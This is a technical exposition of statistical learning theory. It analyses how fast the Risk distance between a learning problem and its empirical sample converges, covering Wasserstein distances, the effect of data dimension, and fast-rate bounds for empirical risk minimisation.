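d_R is deliberately unaffected by names, because Mémoli and colleagues want a problem that is only reformulated to stay at distance zero from the original. Their examples include adding a constant input to a linear regression so that the intercept becomes an ordinary coefficient, and adding a label that the loss function treats exactly like an existing one. They also require that changing only the loss function move the problem by no more than the average change in loss for the predictor where that average is largest. They prove that d_R is the largest distance that meets both requirements. Strictly, it is a pseudometric, since different problems can be at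 distance zero.

The distance is hard to compute. Even deciding whether it is zero, for problems with finitely many inputs and responses, is at least as hard as deciding whether two networks are the same up to relabelling. Mémoli and colleagues therefore intend it for proving bounds, which can be added using the triangle inequality. They show that if a clerk replaces each outcome, with probability ε, by the result of a coin toss, the noisy classification problem is at most ε/2 from the original. If a college knows that 2% of its records have been randomized this way, the distance between the clean true problem and the noisy sample is at most 0.01 plus the distance between the noisy problem and its sample. The college needs a convergence rate to bound that second distance.

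### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Mémoli and colleagues prove that d_R(P, P_n) goes to zero with probability 1 under four conditions:

1. H is compact when the distance between two predictors h and h′ is the average of |ℓ_h − ℓ_h′| under η. Here ℓ_h(x, y) is short for ℓ(h(x), y).
2. The response space Y is compact.
3. The loss function ℓ is continuous.
4. The functions |ℓ_h − ℓ_h′|, for all pairs in H, form a Glivenko–Cantelli class with respect to η.

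The first condition ensures that finitely many predictors can represent all of H under the true distribution. The fourth ensures that the same predictors also represent H on the sample, and the theorem fails without it. For example, let x be uniform on [0, 1], let every response be 0, and let H contain every rule that predicts 1 on finitely many points and 0 elsewhere. Each rule has risk zero, and the distance between any two rules is zero, so the first three conditions hold. But for any sample, some rule predicts 1 on every sampled point and has an empirical risk of 1.

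To see that the distance stays at 1 here, we can use a formula from the same article. The distance from P to a trivial problem with one record, one predictor and no loss is the risk of the worst predictor in H. By the triangle inequality, the highest risk in P and the highest risk in P_n differ by at most d_R(P, P_n). In this example they are 0 and 1. (The article proves the same inequality for the best achievable risks, |B(P_n) − B(P)| ≤ d_R(P, P_n).)

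Two other conditions can replace the fourth. One is that the regions under the graphs of the functions |ℓ_h − ℓ_h′| have finite VC dimension, which does not depend on the data distribution. The other is that |ℓ_h − ℓ_h′| changes little on average over records when h and h′ both change slightly.

The theorem gives no rate. In the journal version, where it is Theorem 69, Mémoli and colleagues write that a quantitative result would be more useful. In Question 71, they ask how the rate depends on the properties of P and P′, and whether one can "bound the convergence rate for specific classes of problems". P′ does not appear in the theorem. In the proof it is P with a finite set of predictors, but in the question it may mean the empirical problem. They add that, judging by the proof, the most important factor is how close the problems are to less complex ones. The 2024 preprint, where the theorem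 is numbered 5.15, does not include the question, and no answer appears to have been published.

### Seven steps through a finite problem

The proof compares P and P_n by way of a much simpler problem, in which inputs, responses and predictors are all finite in number.

It first replaces H with a finite a-net H′, measuring distances between predictors as in the first condition. It then groups the responses into finitely many bands, which Mémoli and colleagues call coarsening. Predictors now output a band instead of a value, and the loss between two bands is the largest loss between any of their members. In the paper's example, the responses run from 0 to 3, the loss is the absolute error, and the bands are [0, 1), [1, 2) and [2, 3]. The loss is then 1 for predicting the right band, 2 for a neighbouring band and 3 for the far band. Coarsening introduces an error b of at most the largest spread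 of the original loss within any pair of bands. For absolute error and bands of width w, this bound is 2w. With three bands it is 2, which is too large to be useful, but with 300 it is 0.02. Because the bound depends only on the loss function, the same bands work for η and for every sample.

Coarsening turns any problem with a compact response space and a continuous loss into a classification problem as close to the original as desired. The last simplification groups two inputs together if every predictor in the net assigns them the same band. This loses nothing, because no remaining predictor distinguishes between such inputs.

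The three simplifications leave a distribution over k cells, each a group of inputs combined with a band of responses. The sample gives an estimate of each cell's probability. Mémoli and colleagues bound the resulting error by ℓ_max times d_TV, where ℓ_max is the largest possible loss and d_TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The proof then undoes the simplifications on the sample.

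| Step | Distance moved, at most |
|---|---|
| Replace H by the net | a |
| Group the responses | b |
| Group the inputs | 0 |
| Replace the cell probabilities by sample shares | ℓ_max · d_TV |
| Ungroup the inputs | 0 |
| Ungroup the responses | b |
| Return from the net to H | a, plus the sampling error in distances between predictors |

The article sets each non-zero term to a multiple of ε, for a total of 6ε, and lets ε go to zero. It does not cover how fast each term can shrink.

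### The proof read as a rate

The bounds in the table give a rate once the fourth and seventh steps have numbers attached. For a distribution on k cells, the expected total variation distance between the true and the sample shares is at most ½·√(k/n), a standard result that *Distributed clustering in partially overlapping feature spaces* (2025) quotes. In the seventh step, let G_n be the expected uniform deviation of the functions |ℓ_h − ℓ_h′|. Adding up the column gives

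E d_R(P, P_n) ≤ 2a + 2b + ½·ℓ_max·√(k/n) + G_n

This inequality is not in the article, but the results it combines are all published. Only the term with k concerns the finite classification problem, and it arises from learning that problem's whole distribution. The terms 2a and 2b measure how far P is from the finite problem, and more data does not reduce them for a fixed net and fixed bands. G_n concerns the original set of predictors. By symmetrisation and the contraction principle, it is at most eight times the Rademacher complexity of H, so it shrinks at the rates that covering numbers give for Δ_n.

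A bound on the mean is enough, because d_R(P, P_n) rarely exceeds its mean by much. Replacing one record changes the sample shares by at most 1/n in total variation, and so moves P_n by at most ℓ_max/n. For losses between 0 and 1, McDiarmid's inequality gives the same margin above the mean as it did for Δ_n. For the total variation term alone, *On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2012) bounds the probability of large deviations directly, including for distributions on a countably infinite number of cells.

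The difficulty is that k, the number of cells, can grow exponentially with the number of predictors in the net. A finer net reduces a but adds predictors, and each added predictor can split every existing group of inputs. With N predictors and m bands, there can be m^N groups of inputs, and so m^(N+1) cells. For 20 classification rules with two responses, that is about two million cells, and reducing the term with k to 0.05 takes about 210 million records. With 30 rules, it takes about a thousand times as many.

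In the worst case, then, n records are enough for a net of only about log n predictors. If a net of radius a needs about 1/a predictors, as it does for thresholds on one score, the bound on the Risk distance falls like 1/log n, and halving it requires squaring the sample size. If the net needs a^(-D) predictors, the bound falls like (log n)^(-1/D). For nonparametric sets whose covering numbers grow like exp(a^(-p)), it falls like (log log n)^(-1/p), which barely shrinks as n grows.

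### Logarithmic rates can be real

For some problems the Risk distance really does converge this slowly, even though Δ_n for N predictors depends only on log N. The proof is somewhat wasteful, as the threshold example will show. The following argument for the slow convergence, which is also not in the article, uses only the definition of d_R.

Suppose each student is described by 100 yes-or-no answers, which are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. Suppose also that nobody graduates, and that rule i predicts graduation when answer i is yes. A student's losses under the 100 rules are then the student's list of answers. There are 2^100 possible lists, and a sample of 10,000 students contains at most 10,000 of them.

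A coupling has to match every possible student with someone in the sample. The mismatch, averaged over the 100 rules, is the share of answers on which the two matched students differ. Only about three lists in ten million differ from a given list in 25 places or fewer, so at most 0.3% of all lists are that close to any of the 10,000 lists in the sample. The average mismatch is therefore at least 0.25, and the worst rule's mismatch is at least as large. A different correspondence doesn't lower this bound, because it only rearranges or repeats answers within the sampled lists and doesn't add new lists.

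So d_R(P, P_n) is at least 0.25, while by the union bound Δ_n is below 0.021 with 95% confidence. With a million students, d_R(P, P_n) is still at least 0.22. Getting it below 0.05 would take more than 10^15 students.

A variant with infinitely many predictors satisfies all four conditions of the convergence theorem and has a logarithmic rate. Each student is described by an infinite list of such answers, and predictor i outputs 1/i when answer i is yes and 0 otherwise. Another predictor always outputs 0. Every response is still 0, and the loss is the absolute error. Since the later predictors are nearly zero everywhere, a net of radius a needs only about 1/a of them, and Δ_n falls like n^(-1/2). But for the predictors numbered from M to 2M, with M a suitable multiple of log n, the counting argument shows that any matching disagrees on a fixed share of their answers. Each disagreement changes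 the loss by about 1/M. The Risk distance is therefore at least of order 1/log n, and the inequality from the proof gives an upper bound of the same order.

This settles a small part of Question 71: a rate for the uniform deviation does not carry over to the Risk distance.

### Threshold rules worked through

Thresholds on a single score also need nets of size about 1/a, but the Risk distance converges far faster. Let the score x be uniform on [0, 1], let the rule with threshold t predict graduation when x ≥ t, and let the loss be 0 or 1. Graduation can depend on the score in any way. Two rules disagree exactly on the students who score between their thresholds, so the distance between the rules is the distance between their thresholds. All four conditions hold: the rules form a compact set, the set of two responses is compact, any loss on the responses is continuous, and the functions |ℓ_h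 − ℓ_h′| are indicators of intervals, which have VC dimension 2.

#### The direct bounds never shrink

Applying the total variation bound directly to η and η_n, without going through the finite problem, gives only d_R ≤ 1, which already holds for losses between 0 and 1. The set of sampled scores has probability 0 under η and probability 1 under η_n, so the total variation distance is 1 for every n. *Distributed clustering in partially overlapping feature spaces* notes this for all distributions with a density.

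Mémoli and colleagues also give a finer bound, a Wasserstein distance. It pairs records from the two distributions so that the average discrepancy within pairs is as small as possible, where the discrepancy between two records is the largest difference in loss under any one predictor. This bound is no better for thresholds. Some threshold lies between any two different scores, so the discrepancy between graduates scoring 0.500 and 0.501 is as large as between graduates at opposite ends of the range. The bound uses the worst threshold for each pair separately, whereas the Risk distance uses one threshold for all pairs, and any one threshold separates few pairs of close neighbours.

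The article's weighted variant, the L^p-Risk distance, avoids this problem by averaging over the predictors according to given weights. With p = 1 and equal weight on all thresholds, moving a graduate from 0.500 to 0.501 costs 0.001. (For the 100 rules above, equal weights would change nothing, because the argument already bounded the average mismatch.)

#### The route through the finite problem gives n^(-1/3)

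Place m thresholds at the midpoints of m equal intervals. Every other threshold is then within a = 1/(2m) of one of them. There are only two responses, so each can be its own band, and b = 0. The m thresholds cut the scores into m + 1 groups, where m independent rules would have produced 2^m. With two responses, k = 2(m + 1), and the inequality becomes

E d_R(P, P_n) ≤ 1/m + ½·√(2(m + 1)/n) + G_n

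Because the functions |ℓ_h − ℓ_h′| are indicators of intervals, G_n is the expected value of the largest gap, over all intervals, between an interval's share of the sample and its true probability. The one-sided Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, applied once in each direction, bounds G_n by 1.26/√n. The first two terms balance when m is about 2n^(1/3), and their sum is then about 1.5·n^(-1/3). At n = 10,000, this gives 43 thresholds and a bound of 0.083, most of which comes from the term with k.

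The same calculation applies to the college's lines in the plane. N lines cut a plane into at most 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 regions. If the scores are bounded and have a bounded density, a net of radius a needs about a^(-2) lines, since a line has two parameters. Then k is of order a^(-4), and balancing a against √(k/n) gives a rate of n^(-1/6). This is still a power of n, but it is slow. If constants are ignored, it is about 0.1 for a million students.

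#### Matching in order of score gives n^(-1/2)

The finite problem loses information because total variation treats all cells as equally far apart. A student in the wrong cell counts as a full error even if the right cell is adjacent. A better coupling for thresholds uses the order of the scores and has an explicit form.

We can match true graduates with sampled graduates in order of score, the lowest 1% with the lowest 1% and so on, and do the same for non-graduates. If the sample has too many graduates, we match the surplus with true non-graduates in any way.

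Consider one threshold t, paired with itself. Two matched students with the same outcome have different losses only if t lies between their scores. Because the matching preserves order, the share of graduates for whom this happens is exactly the gap at t between two curves: the share of all graduates who score below t, and the share of sampled graduates who do. The largest gap over all t is the quantity that the two-sided Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality controls. For n₁ sampled graduates its mean is at most 0.89/√n₁. The same goes for the n₀ other students. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the sample gives at most

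0.89·(√n₀ + √n₁)/n ≤ 1.26/√n

The surplus has an expected size of at most 0.5/√n, and each surplus pair costs at most 1. In total,

E d_R(P, P_n) ≤ 1.8/√n

The bound holds for every distribution of scores and outcomes because the argument does not rely on the uniform distribution. Neither the bound nor the n^(-1/3) calculation appears in the article, which uses threshold rules only to illustrate the compactness condition.

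#### Nothing faster is possible, even for an easy problem

When the best threshold is unique and makes some errors, the best achievable risk typically fluctuates by an amount of order n^(-1/2), and the Risk distance cannot be smaller than that fluctuation. The Risk distance can be this large even when the problem is realizable, because it also depends on the worst thresholds. Suppose every student who scores at least ½ graduates and no one else does. ERM then finds the threshold to within about 1/n, and B(P) and B(P_n) are both zero. But the rules that predict graduation for everyone or for no one both have a true risk of ½, and on the sample the worse of them has a risk of ½ plus the size of the error in the share of graduates. This error averages about 0.4/√n, and by the inequality for highest risks, d_R is at least as large as the error.

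| Bound for thresholds with uniform scores | Order | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation between η and η_n | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Route through the finite problem | n^(-1/3) | 0.083 | 0.016 |
| Matching in order of score | n^(-1/2) | 0.018 | 0.0018 |
| Lower bound, realizable case | n^(-1/2) | 0.004 | 0.0004 |

A measure of closeness designed for minimisation can ignore bad predictors and so converge faster. *A Similarity Measure Between Functions with Applications to Statistical Learning and Optimization* (2025) compares the risk and the empirical risk as functions of d parameters, and allows them to differ by a constant factor as well as an additive error. The additive error is of order √(d/n) in general, but d/n when the risk is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as some parabola. The paper sets the factor to 2 and describes it as crucial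 for the faster rate. The Risk distance doesn't allow such a factor, since it has to account for the losses of every predictor in H.

The coupling for thresholds was easy to find because the real line is ordered. Scores in the plane have no such order, and the quality of the best matching depends on how densely n points can fill the space.

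## How does the dimension of the data limit that convergence?

With several scores, the college can only match each student with sampled students whose scores are similar. The Wasserstein distance W_1 measures how close the matched records can be on average:

W_1(η, η_n) = inf over γ of E_γ |z − z′|

Here z = (x, y) is a record drawn from η, z′ is a record in the sample, γ is a coupling of η and η_n, and |z − z′| is the straight-line distance. If we picture η as a pile of soil, W_1 is the smallest average distance we must move the soil to form n equal heaps, one at each sampled record. Unlike the total variation distance, W_1 shrinks as the sampled records fill the space, even if η has a density.

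### How finely n points fill a space

Suppose the records are uniform on a cube of side 1 in D dimensions. A ball of radius r has volume v·r^D, where v depends only on D. The balls of radius r around the n sampled records therefore fill at most n·v·r^D of the cube, and everything outside them is further than r from the whole sample. Integrating over r shows that the average distance from a record to the nearest sampled record is at least

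D/(D + 1) · (n·v)^(-1/D)

The best any matching can do is send every record to its nearest neighbour in the sample, so W_1 is at least the average distance between them. This gives a lower bound of about 0.21 for D = 10 and a sample of a million records. The argument doesn't use randomness, so the bound also holds for a million points chosen by hand, with any weights. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, prove a bound of this kind for general distributions.

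Besides leaving gaps, a sample usually puts too many points in some parts of the cube. The share of the sample in the left half is typically wrong by about 0.4/√n, and a matching has to move the surplus from one half to the other. This adds an amount of order n^(-1/2) to the average distance moved, whatever the dimension. On a line, where the gaps are only of order 1/n, this is the main source of error.

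Weed and Bach show that these two costs make up nearly the whole total by building a coupling in stages. They cut the cube in half along every axis, then repeatedly cut each piece the same way. After k cuts there are 2^(kD) cells of side 2^(-k). At stage k, they move surplus records between neighbouring cells, over a distance of order 2^(-k). The errors in the cells' shares add up to at most √(2^(kD)/n) on average, so stage k adds about 2^(-k)·2^(kD/2)/√n to the total. Adding up the stages gives the same sum as chaining, with the entropy exponent p equal to D. For D = 1 the coarse stages dominate and the total is of order n^(-1/2). For D ≥ 3 the finest useful stage dominates. Its cells hold about one record each, so their side and the total are both of order n^(-1/D).

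At D = 2 all stages contribute equally, and their sum gives a rate of log n/√n. *A short proof on the rate of convergence of the empirical measure* (Divol, 2021) obtains the faster rate √(log n/n) for densities bounded above and below on a torus (a cube with opposite faces joined, which removes boundary effects).

| Dimension D | Rate of W_1 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 | Data needed to halve W_1 |
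|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(-1/2) | 0.01 | 0.001 | 4 times |
| 2 | √(log n/n) | 0.030 | 0.0037 | slightly over 4 times |
| 3 | n^(-1/3) | 0.046 | 0.01 | 8 times |
| 5 | n^(-1/5) | 0.16 | 0.063 | 32 times |
| 10 | n^(-1/10) | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1,024 times |

The numbers leave out constants. A lucky or unlucky sample changes them little. Weed and Bach show that if no two records are more than 1 apart, W_1 has the same small margin above its mean as Δ_n, in any dimension.

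### W_1 as a uniform deviation

W_1 also fits the theory of uniform convergence. A function f is 1-Lipschitz if its value never changes by more than the distance moved. For any coupling, the difference between the average of f under η and its average on the sample is the average of f(z) − f(z′) over matched pairs, which is at most the average of |z − z′|. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem states that the best f reaches this limit:

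W_1(η, η_n) = sup over 1-Lipschitz f of |E_η f − E_(η_n) f|

W_1 is therefore the uniform deviation Δ_n of a learning problem whose losses are the set of all 1-Lipschitz functions. Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024) state in *Statistical Optimal Transport* that W_1 is at most ε exactly when the sample average of every 1-Lipschitz function is within ε of its true mean.

One such function, the distance from z to the nearest sampled record, shows why the rate is slow. It is zero at every sampled record, but in the ten-dimensional cube its true average is at least 0.21 for a million records. For a function fixed before sampling, the error is of order n^(-1/2) in any dimension. Weed and Bach add that other ways of choosing n points can beat random sampling for a single function, but no choice of points and weights improves the exponent 1/D for all Lipschitz functions together.

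### The dimension that counts

Records with 50 measurements may vary in far fewer than 50 independent ways. Weed and Bach define the dimension of a distribution by how many small balls are needed to cover most of it. Let N_ε(η, τ) be the smallest number of balls of diameter ε that cover all but a share τ of the probability, and let

d_ε(η, τ) = log N_ε(η, τ) / log(1/ε)

If the number of balls grows like ε^(-s), this ratio tends to s. The lower Wasserstein dimension is the limit, as τ goes to 0, of the lower limit of d_ε(η, τ) as ε goes to 0. The upper dimension for W_1 is the smallest s above 2 for which d_ε(η, ε^(s/(s−2))) is at most s in the limit of small ε. This second definition leaves out a share of the records that shrinks with ε, so a few scattered records do not raise the dimension.

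For every s above the upper dimension, the mean of W_1 is at most a constant times n^(-1/s). For every t below the lower dimension, W_1 is at least a constant times n^(-1/t). The two dimensions agree for many natural distributions, including those with a density on a convex body, a smooth surface or a self-similar fractal of dimension at least 2. If three underlying abilities smoothly determine 50 test results, the rate is therefore about n^(-1/3) rather than n^(-1/50). For a million students, ignoring constants, this means 0.01 rather than 0.76.

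These results describe very large n, and convergence can be faster before then. Suppose again that no two records are more than 1 apart, and that all of them lie in m balls of radius r. Weed and Bach prove that the mean of W_1 is at most 12·√(m/n) when n is at most m/(2r)². With ten clusters of radius 0.001, the bound holds for samples of up to 2.5 million, and at that size it equals 0.024. The records may fill all ten dimensions within each cluster, but this doesn't slow convergence until the sample is large enough to resolve detail inside the clusters.

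A similar result holds for records near a low-dimensional set. If every record is within 0.001 of a suitable three-dimensional set, the bound falls like n^(-1/3) until n is about 37 million, even if the records have a density in 50 dimensions. The bound is numerically weak because its constant is about 91. It exceeds 1, and so gives no information, for samples of fewer than roughly 750,000 records.

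The slowdown can take almost any form. Weed and Bach construct a distribution whose errors match, up to a constant factor, nearly any sequence that falls ever more slowly and eventually like a power of n. An exponent measured between a thousand and a million records therefore may not hold at a billion. This is a problem for explanations of neural networks' learning curves that rely on the dimension of the data.

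### From matched records to matched losses

The Wasserstein bound of Mémoli and colleagues, which uses the largest difference in loss under any predictor, was useless for thresholds because their losses jump. But if moving a record a distance r never changes any predictor's loss by more than L·r, that difference is at most L times the ordinary distance, and

d_R(P, P_n) ≤ L·W_1(η, η_n)

For example, suppose the college predicts a student's first-year grade average y from nine inputs, with all ten quantities scaled between 0 and 1. The predictors are x ↦ ⟨w, x⟩ for weight vectors w of length at most 1, and the loss is |⟨w, x⟩ − y|. Then L = √2, and the expected Risk distance is at most of order n^(-1/10).

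The linear rules for predicting graduation need a different argument, because their losses are 0 or 1. Suppose we match true students to sampled students with the same outcome, and no matched pair is more than r apart. A line can separate a pair only if the true student is within r of the line. When the scores have a bounded density, the share of true students that close to the line is at most a constant times r. Divol reports that García Trillos and Slepčev found matchings in which the largest distance is of order (log n/n)^(1/D) for D ≥ 3, for densities bounded above and below on a convex region. In the plane, they found an order of (log n)^(3/4)/√n.

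If the densities of graduates' and non-graduates' scores both meet these conditions, the Risk distance for lines in the plane falls like n^(-1/2), up to a power of log n. The earlier argument, which went through a finite problem, gave only n^(-1/6). For a million students, ignoring constants, the new bound is 0.007 and the earlier one is 0.1. But with ten scores per student instead of two, the new argument gives only about n^(-1/10).

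### A lower bound for the Risk distance

These rates would depend on the dimension even with a better matching. Mémoli and colleagues do not give a lower bound that shows this, but one follows from the definition of d_R and the covering argument.

Let h₁, …, h_k be predictors in H, and let v(z) be the list of their losses on a record z. Suppose that for a random z, v(z) has a bounded density on k-dimensional space. Now take any coupling and any correspondence. The correspondence pairs each h_i with some predictor h′_i of the empirical problem. Let v′(z′) be the list of losses of h′₁, …, h′_k on a sampled record z′. There are only n sampled records, so v′(z′) takes at most n different values.

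The mismatch of the worst pair of predictors is at least the average mismatch over the k pairs. That average is 1/k times the expected sum of absolute differences between v(z) and v′(z′), and so at least 1/k times the average distance from v(z) to the nearest of n points. The covering argument applies to those n points wherever they lie, so

d_R(P, P_n) ≥ c·n^(-1/k)

for every sample, where c depends on k and on the bound for the density. The argument for the 100 yes-or-no rules was the same, with the corners of a 100-dimensional cube in place of a density.

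In the regression problem we can take k = 10. One predictor has w = 0, and the other nine predict −x₁, …, −x₉. Their losses are y, x₁ + y, …, x₉ + y, because all ten quantities are non-negative. If the records are uniform on the cube, this list is a linear image of the record with determinant 1, so its density is at most 1. Working through the constants gives

d_R(P, P_n) ≥ 0.206·n^(-1/10)

The exponent 1/10 is therefore exact for this problem. Choosing eleven predictors would not give a slower rate, because eleven Lipschitz losses of a ten-dimensional record cannot have a density in eleven dimensions.

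For the linear graduation rules, the list of losses contains only zeros and ones and has no density. But a randomly chosen plane separates two students with probability proportional to the distance between their scores. With a long list of planes, each sampled student's losses can therefore be close only to the losses of students in a small region, however we pair the rules. Counting regions as before gives a lower bound of order n^(-1/D), where D is now the number of scores.

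### What a good matching demands beyond good prediction

If we ignore constants, the Risk distance for the regression problem with a million students is about n^(-1/10) ≈ 0.25, while the uniform deviation of the risks, Δ_n, is about √(10/n) ≈ 0.003. The gap remains when we include the constants. When the records are uniformly distributed, the Risk distance is at least 0.052 for every sample of this size, but the mean of Δ_n is below 0.008, by symmetrisation and the contraction principle.

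The reason is that d_R requires one coupling for all predictors. To estimate the risk of a single predictor, the college only needs its average loss. It can even easily estimate the full distribution of that loss, which Mémoli and colleagues call the predictor's loss profile, for all predictors at once. The records with |⟨w, x⟩ − y| ≤ t lie between two parallel planes, and the family of such regions has a VC dimension proportional to D. So the largest W_1 distance between a predictor's true and empirical loss profiles falls like √(D/n). If we could choose a separate coupling for each predictor, the comparison would converge at that rate.

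A single matching also has to reproduce the joint distribution of the predictors' losses. Suppose H consists of ten predictors, each paired with itself. Up to a factor of ten, the smallest mismatch is then the Wasserstein distance between the true and empirical distributions of the list of ten losses. By duality, this distance is small only if the sample gives accurate averages for every Lipschitz function of the ten losses. ERM uses only ten of these functions, the individual losses. A million students are enough to rank the predictors but too few to show which combinations of losses occur.

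The sliced Wasserstein distance avoids the problem by projecting the data onto one line at a time and averaging the resulting distances. Points can be matched differently on each line, and the sliced version of W_1 converges at the rate n^(-1/2) in any dimension. In *Limit Distribution Theory for the Smooth 1-Wasserstein Distance with Applications*, Sadhu, Goldfeld and Kato (2021) consider it a poor substitute for the ordinary Wasserstein distance.

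### The related Gromov–Wasserstein distance

Mémoli and colleagues modelled the Risk distance on the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares distributions on two different spaces. To compute the latter, one couples the two distributions, draws two matched pairs (x, y) and (x′, y′) independently, and compares the distance from x to x′ with the distance from y to y′. Rotating or relabelling a space therefore doesn't change the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, just as reformulating a problem doesn't change d_R. If every predictor is a constant and the loss is the distance from that constant, the L¹-Risk distance is a relaxed form of the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, with one coupling for the data and a separate one for the predictors.

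*Gromov-Wasserstein Distances* (2022) gives sharp sample-complexity rates for the quadratic Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares squared distances. The rate depends on the smaller of the two dimensions, although the paper's first version gave a bound with the larger one. When the smaller dimension d exceeds 4, the rate is n^(-2/d). *Convergence of Empirical Gromov-Wasserstein Distance* (Kato and Wang, 2025) extends this rate from compact supports to distributions with finite polynomial moments. It also shows that no estimator can do better in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. Dimension therefore still limits convergence, even though the distance ignores rotations and how points are labelled.

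Leung, Okada and Wong (2026), in *Sample Complexity for the 2-Gromov-Wasserstein Distance*, treat the version with ordinary Euclidean distances. They prove that the expected error in the squared Gromov–Wasserstein distance is at most of order

n^(-2/max(d, 4)), with an extra factor of log n when d = 4

and that this is sharp apart from the logarithm. Their proof expresses Euclidean distance through half-spaces, much like the random planes above. If both dimensions are ten, the rate is n^(-1/5), or 0.063 for a million observations from each distribution.

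This rate describes the error in the squared distance, so it can't be compared directly with n^(-1/10). If the two distributions are the same, a squared distance of 0.063 means a distance of 0.25, as for W_1. If the true distance is 0.5, an error of 0.063 in the square changes the distance by only about 0.063. Comparing two clearly different distributions can therefore take less data than showing that a sample is close to its source. The Risk distance averages absolute differences instead of squares, so it may not show the same gain.

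### Smoothing and regularisation

Smoothing the data improves the exponent but increases the constant. Sadhu and colleagues add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every direction to both distributions before measuring W_1. For fixed σ, this smoothed distance between η and η_n falls like n^(-1/2) in any dimension, provided η has enough finite moments. In the dual form, the noise replaces each Lipschitz function's value at a point with an average over nearby points, which flattens functions such as the distance to the nearest sampled record.

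For Lipschitz losses, the Risk distance between the two smoothed problems also converges to zero at this rate. The lower bound for d_R no longer applies, because the noisy sample is not confined to n points. But the constant grows quickly as σ shrinks. Sadhu and colleagues bound the smoothed distance by a multiple of σ^(1−D/2)·log n/√n. With D = 10, σ = 0.1 and a million records, the factor σ^(1−D/2)/√n alone is 10, so the bound is too large to be useful.

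Smoothing also changes the distance by up to 2σ√D. To recover the original W_1, we have to shrink σ as n grows. If we ignore the logarithm, the two errors balance when σ is about n^(-1/D), and the total is again of order n^(-1/D).

Entropic regularisation instead penalises couplings that concentrate on precise matches. According to Sadhu and colleagues, it also gives a rate of n^(-1/2) for smooth costs and bounded data, but the cost |z − z′| in W_1 is not smooth, and the regularised quantity is no longer a metric.

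If η has a smooth density, smoothing the sample but not η can bring the two closer. Divol shows that when the density has smoothness s, roughly the number of its derivatives, a suitably smoothed sample converges to η in W_1 at rate n^(-(s+1)/(2s+D)). For s = 1, D = 10 and a million records, this rate is 0.1, compared with 0.25 without smoothing, ignoring constants. If the losses are Lipschitz, the college could get closer to P by training on the smoothed distribution, but it would no longer be solving P_n.

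## When does the learned predictor improve faster than one over the square root of the sample size?

Like the Risk distance, the bound 2Δ_n includes noise from bad predictors, so it is often too loose for ERM. ERM can choose a good predictor without estimating each risk accurately, because its choice depends only on how the predictors rank, and the ranking depends on differences between their losses.

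Suppose two of the college's rules both have an error rate of 0.2 and disagree on 1% of students. In a sample of n = 10,000, each error rate has a standard deviation of 0.004. Errors on students where the rules agree are common to both and cancel, so the difference between the two error rates has a standard deviation of at most √(0.01/n) = 0.001. Comparing a rule with the best one is therefore less noisy when the two disagree on fewer students.

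### From smaller noise to a faster rate

Van der Laan's guide builds this observation into a proof with three steps. Let h* be a predictor with the lowest true risk, so that R(h*) = B(P). Since ĥ minimises the empirical risk, R_n(ĥ) − R_n(h*) is at most zero. Subtracting it from the excess risk gives the basic inequality:

R(ĥ) − R(h*) ≤ [R(ĥ) − R(h*)] − [R_n(ĥ) − R_n(h*)]

The right-hand side is the sampling error in a single quantity, the average difference in loss between ĥ and h*. Bounding the sampling errors in their two losses separately by Δ_n would give 2Δ_n again.

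The second step, local concentration, bounds this error in terms of the variance of the loss difference. Write ℓ_h for the loss of h on a random record, and σ_h for the standard deviation of ℓ_h − ℓ_h*. For one fixed h and losses between 0 and 1, Bernstein's inequality bounds the sampling error, with probability at least 1 − δ, by a constant times

σ_h·√(log(2/δ)/n) + log(2/δ)/n

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the losses, so its bound does not shrink with σ_h. Because ERM chooses ĥ from the data, the proof needs a bound that holds for all predictors at once, each with its own σ_h. If H has dimension d (the VC dimension, for example), such a bound is of order σ_h·√(d/n) + d/n, up to logarithmic factors.

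In the third step, the excess risk appears on both sides of the inequality. If r is the excess risk of ĥ, and σ_h² is never larger than the excess risk of h, then r is at most about √(r·d/n), ignoring constants and the second term. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, the argument without localisation gives r ≤ √(d/n) ≈ 0.032. Substituting 0.032 for r on the right-hand side lowers the bound to 0.0056, and substituting again gives 0.0024. The bounds converge to r = d/n = 0.001, where the two sides are equal.

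### The Bernstein condition

The assumption that σ_h² is at most the excess risk is a special case of the Bernstein condition. Van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning*, state it with an exponent β between 0 and 1 and a constant K. For every h in H,

E(ℓ_h − ℓ_h*)² ≤ K·(R(h) − R(h*))^β

For losses between 0 and 1, the condition always holds with β = 0 and K = 1, which gives no information. A larger β means that predictors with nearly the best risk must also have nearly the same losses as h*, record by record.

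To find the rate, substitute the condition into the local bound. Ignoring K and other constants, r ≤ √(r^β·d/n), so r^(1−β/2) ≤ √(d/n), and

r ≤ (d/n)^(1/(2−β))

The second term of the local bound, d/n, is never larger than this when d is less than n.

| β | Excess risk | d = 10, n = 10,000 | Sample for an excess risk of 0.001, d = 10 | Data needed to halve the excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
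| 0 | (d/n)^(1/2) | 0.032 | 10,000,000 | 4 times |
| 1/2 | (d/n)^(2/3) | 0.01 | 316,000 | 2.8 times |
| 1 | d/n | 0.001 | 10,000 | 2 times |

The omitted logarithmic factors can matter at these sample sizes. For sets of finite VC dimension, van der Laan's bound with β = 1 contains a factor of log(n/d), which is 6.9 here and turns 0.001 into about 0.007.

### The critical radius

For sets of predictors without a finite dimension, the critical radius takes the place of √(d/n). It comes from the localised Rademacher complexity, which measures how well loss differences can correlate with random signs when only small differences count. Let g = ℓ_h − ℓ_h*, and let ‖g‖ be its root mean square under the data distribution. For a radius ρ,

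Rad_n(ρ) = E sup over g with ‖g‖ ≤ ρ of (1/n)·[σ₁g(z₁) + … + σ_ng(z_n)]

where z₁, …, z_n are the sampled records and σ₁, …, σ_n are again random signs. The critical radius ρ_n is the smallest ρ for which Rad_n(ρ) ≤ ρ². Van der Laan proves that if the Bernstein condition holds with β = 1 and the losses lie between 0 and 1, the excess risk of ERM is at most a constant times

K·(ρ_n² + log(1/δ)/n)

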